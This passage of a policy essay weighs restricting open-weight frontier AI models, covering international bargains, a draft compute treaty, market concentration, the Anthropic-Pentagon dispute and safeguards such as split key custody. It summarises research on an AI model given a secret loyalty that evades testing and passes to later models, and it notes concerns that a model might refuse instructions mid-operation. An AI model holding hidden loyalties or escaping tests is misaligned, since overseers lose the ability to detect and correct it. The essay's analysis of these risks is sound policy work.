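Hedlin thinks an agreement would be easier to reach if both countries published frontier models, since each would give up something similar. If the United States had no strong open-weight models, China might see a limit as an attempt to cripple its industry. With Amazon's Ergo, the United States now has something to give up, but the exchange would still be unequal. American companies lead with closed models, which the limit would not cover, while Chinese companies rely on open weights to win customers.

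### Access in exchange for restraint

China would probably want something in return, most obviously advanced chips. But more chips would help Chinese laboratories build the next dangerous model sooner, so the United States would depend more on China keeping its promise. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If so, relaxing them is also worth less to China than American negotiators might hope.

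Other countries would lose free access to strong models with little say in the decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by promising to help states without nuclear weapons use peaceful nuclear technology. The Stanford memo considers an equivalent for AI, in which the United States guarantees a country access to frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. This might appeal even to a country that can do most things with ordinary open-weight models, since it may want the best ones for a few tasks.

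The first problem the memo raises is that people abroad may not trust the guarantee, since they took the June directive mainly as proof that Washington could switch off their AI. A provider could put servers in the partner country to make a sudden cut-off harder, but this would also make the weights easier for people there to steal. Users can run a downloaded model without any such guarantee, which is much of its appeal.

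Each side's interests also make a deal difficult. The United States has a reason to bargain with India, which has valuable data, or Brazil, which has energy, but less reason to offer good terms to a country with neither. Many governments worry more about jobs and dependence on foreign companies than about pandemics or rogue AI, so they might accept a guarantee of affordable access and do little to enforce the safety conditions. The memo suggests that a serious cross-border attack could change their priorities.

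A time limit might make the bargain more attractive. Governments could agree to withhold a dangerous model for, say, a year while software companies and hospitals prepared, and then let the developer publish it. Countries outside the agreement would still get the model, only later. The delay would help more against hacking than against biological threats, because defences against those might not be ready within a year.

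### Talks and proposals in late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk, but about less demanding measures. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) described the planned dialogue as a sign that the rivalry was changing, more than that tension was easing, because both governments were tightening their control of frontier AI. Xi visited the White House for a summit in late September. AsiaOne reported that the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a communication channel for incidents that month. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

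An incident channel could be useful after a model is released, though it does not restrict what anyone may publish. If American testers found that a Chinese model could attack a common type of power station, they could use the channel to warn Beijing before criminals noticed. Regular talks could also let the two sides compare tests, which they would have to do before agreeing on a threshold.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, the European Union, India and Brazil, so it brings together the main publishers of weights and many of their users. The subjects announced did not include a limit on publishing weights. Independent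 checks before release would come closest to one, if members required developers to act on the results.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, goes much further. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits AI training, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared sites that inspectors could monitor, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

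A model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 would reach the 10²⁴ limit after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion. The treaty would rule out the next Kimi, along with the next Claude and GPT. American companies would give up their closed frontier models too, which removes the imbalance of an agreement that covers only open weights. But both countries would have to give up far more, and the institute acknowledges that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

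The treaty could not recall K3.1 Pro, but it would affect some of the machines that run it. A server with eight B200 chips exceeds the treaty's limit, which is the computing power of 16 H100s, so its owner would have to move it to a monitored site. Four desktop computers that can run K3 slowly would fall well below the limit. The ban on research would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre but cannot easily tell whether a mathematician at home has found a way to train the same model with a tenth as many chips.

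## Who would gain power if access were restricted?

Under any form of restriction, someone would still hold the weights of frontier models. That holder could use the models on other people and decide who else may use them. The most likely holders are a national leader and their agencies, a few licensed companies, and the one or two countries where those companies are based. Some opponents of restriction fear these holders more than they fear hackers or terrorists.

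### Ruling without many helpers

So far, seizing power or keeping it illegally has required many people to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers avoided using force, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. A leader with enough autonomous weapons and AI officials would no longer depend on soldiers and civil servants who might refuse orders. An executive or a spy could also give a model a secret loyalty to one person that tests didn't reveal. Because developers use AI to build their next models, that loyalty might pass to later models. Or a small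 group could have sole access to a model far better than any other at hacking, weapons design or political planning.

Restricting frontier weights to a few holders makes such exclusive access more likely. It also makes a secret loyalty in a model harder to find, because fewer outsiders can examine the weights. It affects autonomous weapons less, because an army could also build them with open-weight models.

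Nobody has attempted a coup using privileged access to AI. The most worrying scenarios depend on future systems that could replace most soldiers and officials. Even a model that is excellent at hacking cannot physically occupy a parliament. But some existing checks on seizing power would weaken long before AI replaced all soldiers and officials.

AI could replace many of the people a government needs for mass surveillance. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch some 16 million people. If a model read everything that 16 million people write or say on the phone, at an assumed 7,000 tokens per person per day, it would process 112 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $112,000 a day, or about $41 million a year. The model would make mistakes, and the government would still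 need police to act on its reports, but it would not need tens of thousands of listeners, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist.

An intelligence agency with the only strong hacking model could also find software flaws worldwide and keep them for its own use. The US National Security Agency did this on a small scale when it discovered a flaw in Windows and exploited it for about five years, leaving the public unknowingly exposed. Hackers obtained the agency's tool and published it in 2017. Microsoft had released a fix by then, but many organisations had not installed it, and the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

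### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A private supplier can sometimes refuse to help a government. The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

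Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its dates for the dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department from a court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept the phrase, and the company refused on the 26th. By 3 March Hegseth and President Trump had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Claude.

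A demand for "any lawful use" is broader than it sounds. American agencies can buy location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and no US statute bans autonomous weapons. A limit in a supplier's contract can therefore matter even when the government obeys the law.

The government also has a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* objects to a company embedding itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. A commander also needs to know that a model will not refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but weaker reasons to stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work.

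Two courts have reached different conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the label that Hegseth had imposed under one law, along with the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and she called the government's record of its reasons "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her ruling leaves the military free to replace Claude with another product (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

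On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that a heavily restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

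In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

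One company's refusal to allow certain uses of its AI is a weak check when its competitors want the contract. Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the uses it objected to. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

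Still, because Anthropic refused, the public learned what the Pentagon wanted, two courts examined the government's reasons, and an official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. If the state had owned Anthropic, Hegseth would not have had to negotiate a contract with an outside company that could refuse him, and nobody would have had an obvious right to sue. Employees could still have objected, but they would have risked prison if they revealed classified plans. Congress could have withheld money, but it might never have heard of the disagreement.

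Licensing would leave the company formally independent, but officials could threaten to revoke its permission to hold a frontier model, which would be a stronger threat than Hegseth had.

### One government project or several companies

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, compares a single Western effort to build artificial general intelligence with several competing ones. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note and warn against being confident either way. Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

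A company with competitors has to sell its best models to keep up, so other people can use them too. A single project wouldn't face that pressure and could keep its strongest system for itself. It would also work more closely with the government. A president can supervise one project in more detail than five, so fewer people would be able to refuse. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.

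A simple calculation shows how much extra inspectors could help. Suppose any one expert team has a 30% chance of discovering a secret loyalty in a model. Five teams working independently would have an 83% chance that at least one succeeded:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83

However, competitors can normally test only a closed model's answers, not its weights, so their chances may be much lower than this. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will build a dangerous or disloyal model. If each of five developers had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 23%. That model would face four rivals with comparable models, whereas a disloyal model from a single project would face none.

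A single project might be safer in other ways. It would have fewer systems to guard and more money for security, and Western companies would not rush to beat one another. But it would be a more attractive target for foreign spies, and China might respond by speeding up its work. Forethought finds the overall effect on theft and on the race with China unclear.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. They doubt that this would be as reliable as real competition, because the government could later withdraw permission. The Pentagon dispute supports their worry about the state's influence, but it also shows that having several companies does not guarantee independence from it, because a government can play them off against one another.

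### The companies that keep the weights

Licensing would leave frontier models with private companies in an already concentrated market. Three providers handle about 88% of American businesses' use of language models through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, a start-up that develops open models and would benefit if policymakers worried about concentration.

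Kostanyan took the figure from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm and major investor in Anthropic, as Dataconomy notes. Menlo benefits if Anthropic and its closest competitors look dominant, so it has an interest in a high number. The evidence behind such figures is also fairly thin. According to BigDATAwire (2025), an earlier Menlo report from 2025 relied on a survey of 150 technical leaders and put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another investor, surveyed 100 executives and put OpenAI first.

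The two investors disagree about which company leads but name the same three companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The market is probably very concentrated, even if 88% is too precise. But the estimate predates the strong open-weight models of 2026 and probably leaves out most models that companies run on their own machines.

A company with few competitors can raise prices, change its terms or refuse a customer. It can see which of its customers' products succeed and copy them. It can also use its strongest model for its own research months before anyone else gets it. Anthropic had good security reasons for limiting Project Glasswing to selected partners, but this meant one company decided whose software would get the best available protection.

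Open-weight models limit this power because customers can switch to them. If the law reserved frontier models for licensed companies, customers could switch only between licence holders. Security officials would have a reason to keep the number of licences small, since each holder is another place from which someone could steal or misuse a model, but competition authorities would want more.

The companies that hold the weights depend on even larger companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and that Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which Google also backs. The AI companies spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services. A licensing scheme could therefore strengthen Microsoft, Amazon and Google even if none of them applied for a licence.

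### Countries without a frontier model

A country that relies on a foreign closed model must accept the supplier's prices and rules, and its officials' requests pass through machines that the supplier controls. The supplier's government can also cut the country off, as the June directive showed. Kostanyan compares this reliance to renting and argues that a country that downloads the weights owns what it builds on.

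Rich countries can reduce their dependence by paying for data centres or backing a national developer, but poorer countries have fewer choices. Zoe Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. A government without one would have to rent computers abroad to run a model of Kimi K3's size, though it could run a smaller open-weight model at home.

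The lag also affects countries differently. If a rule kept frontier models in the United States and China, Kenya's banks and hospitals might get comparable tools years later. Security fixes to Firefox protect Kenyans as well as Americans, but a foreign company has little reason to examine software that only Kenya's tax office uses. But countries with few security staff are also especially exposed when someone publishes a model that is good at hacking. Poorer countries could therefore lose whether models are restricted or openly released, and they have little influence over the choice.

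Individuals can depend on foreign companies too. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI tools with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company keeps her questions on its servers, where an employee might steal them or a government might demand them. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) argues that she is safe only if she runs a model on her own computer. Closed services also usually require a bank card, which excludes billions of people.

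Some of Gladstein's claims are overstated. Gladstein writes that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face, but China has blocked that site since 2023. Police can also search a laptop, and a private model does not hide messages sent from the laptop. Gladstein accuses top American AI companies of opposing open weights, but OpenAI and Google signed the July letter supporting them, and Amodei has said he does not want a ban.

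The central point about privacy is sound, but it applies less to frontier models. Gladstein acknowledges that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. A frontier model needs a server that few dissidents could buy or hide. A ban limited to frontier weights would leave laptop-sized models legal, at least at first. The ban would affect activists later, because developers make many good small models by distilling large ones, and because a small model may eventually pass the danger threshold.

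### How much power open weights would spread

If two organisations have the same weights, the one with far more computers gains more power from them. At eight chips per copy, a government with 100,000 modern chips could run 12,500 copies of Kimi K3 continuously, while a newspaper with one server could run a single copy. The newspaper still benefits from a private model, but it cannot match the government's capacity to read messages, search for software flaws or write propaganda.

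Most of the chips for running open-weight models come from Nvidia, which has also acquired Hugging Face, according to Gladstein. Nvidia would therefore also own the main place to get the models. People who already have a copy could keep using it, but they would rely on Nvidia for new hardware and on companies like Moonshot for the next model.

Governments can also run open-weight models, and no developer can impose conditions on their use. Grogan counts this as an advantage for governments. If the Pentagon holds the weights, no supplier can withdraw the model or change its rules. According to To Vima's *Top AI Companies Agree to Pentagon Deals for Classified Work*, the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies include Nvidia's open Nemotron models, and Reflection, Kostanyan's employer, was also among the eight. A dictatorship could likewise use Kimi K3 to read its citizens' messages,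 and Moonshot could not stop it.

Open weights, like state ownership, remove a supplier's power to refuse a government the use of a model, but they also give journalists, courts and opposition parties the same model. This helps them most against a coup that relies on abilities only the plotters have, because they could use the model to find the flaws the plotters planned to exploit. It helps much less against surveillance, because the government also controls the phone networks and the police.

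Supporters of restriction add that wide access to a weapon can destroy the freedoms it was meant to protect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, he argues, civilisation might survive only with constant surveillance of everyone, which people would probably accept after a few cities were destroyed.

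If an open-weight model helped someone cause a pandemic, a government might search private computers for weights and also restrict much weaker models. Governments have expanded their powers after much smaller attacks. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with one senator voting against it, and the National Security Agency later used the law to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Adopting a narrow rule calmly, before such a pandemic, could protect more freedom than leaving a government to adopt a broad one in panic afterwards.

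This argument is persuasive for biological weapons, if a model can give many people the ability to make them. It is weaker for hacking, because cyberattacks are already common and democracies have responded mostly with better security and ordinary policing. A government could also use the same argument to justify almost any monopoly, so it should have to show first that the danger is real.

### Remedies and their precedents

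*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing powerful models with several independent institutions, so that no small group has them alone. A legislature could have its own access and technical staff. The US Congress did something similar with budgets in 1974, when it set up the Congressional Budget Office to avoid depending on the president's figures. The office has worked well for half a century. An AI equivalent could check what a government's model can do and whether the model has a hidden loyalty, but only if its staff could examine the weights.

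Courts would need technical help too. During the Anthropic case, one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box" and suggested that its unpredictability was a reason to trust the Pentagon's judgement (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Technical advisers might make judges less inclined to defer for that reason. But judges also defer because they do not want to manage military supplies during a conflict. The same court gave this reason in April when it refused to suspend Anthropic's supply-chain risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

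Secret oversight has a mixed record. The American court that approves surveillance for intelligence purposes rejected about a dozen of some 34,000 applications in its first 33 years, though its judges required changes to others. It repeatedly approved the collection of phone records under the Patriot Act. Congress ended that programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it to the press. Oversight of a state-held model would need some public reporting as well as closed hearings.

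A holder could also be required to publish its reasons for refusing access and let people appeal. In 1887, Congress imposed similar duties on railways, making them publish their rates and forbidding them to favour some customers unfairly. Such rules could stop an AI company from using safety as a pretext to refuse a competitor access. They are harder to apply to real security decisions, since publishing detailed grounds for refusal would help attackers get around them. Exceptions for emergencies can also make the rules ineffective. Anthropic complains that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required.

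Another option is split custody, in which several institutions each hold part of the key that unlocks the weights. Suppose five bodies each hold a part and any three can unlock the model. If a plotter had an independent 20% chance of winning over each body, the chance of winning over at least three would be about 6%. The model could still be unlocked if any two holders were unavailable.

Split keys already work in practice. The organisation that manages internet addresses keeps the master key for part of the system in secure hardware, and needs at least three of seven trusted volunteers to activate it. American nuclear crews also need two people to carry out a launch order, but this does not restrain the president, who can give the order alone. Five keyholders appointed by one president would have the same weakness. The keys also protect the weights only while nobody is using them. Once a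 model is running, the keyholders need some other way to control what people do with it.

Researchers and allies could receive guaranteed access. Expert panels allot time on public telescopes, and a similar panel could allot time on a frontier model. But allies have reason to be wary of promises. Britain helped build the first atomic bomb under a 1943 agreement with the United States, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut British scientists off from American nuclear secrets. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built its own bombs. An ally would be safer with a share in decisions, or with its own servers and copy of the weights, than with a promise alone.

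Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, gave its members a share in decisions. Members' shares depended on how much they used the satellites, and from 1973 none could cast more than 40% of the votes. More than 100 countries eventually joined. Hadshar has discussed Intelsat with Forethought as a model for an AI project that treats the technology as commercial infrastructure. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers the case for and against an international project and includes a draft treaty. Intelsat is a good precedent for sharing a service and its profits, but its members never had to decide who could be trusted with something as easy to copy as model weights.

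Time limits can stop an emergency power from becoming permanent by default. Several parts of the Patriot Act had expiry dates, which forced Congress to debate them again. It usually renewed them, although three lapsed in 2020. A law reserving frontier models for the state could expire after two years unless lawmakers voted to continue it. The law should not require the weights to be published automatically on that date, because the model might still be dangerous and lawmakers could not undo the release.

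Bostrom proposes an alternative to a state project in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI, people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them, and the host country would strengthen the rules on their conduct. This would spread the profits while relying mostly on existing company law. Stock markets are a well-tested way to spread profits, even for firms with military importance, and Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026.

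But shares do not necessarily bring control. Founders can keep most of the votes through a special class of shares, and the host government can still order a company to cut off foreign customers, whoever owns it. People and countries without money would also own very little. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, 1% of the company would cost about $8.5 billion, more than Rwanda's government spends in a year. Unless somebody gave them shares, the poorest countries would still depend on the same few companies.
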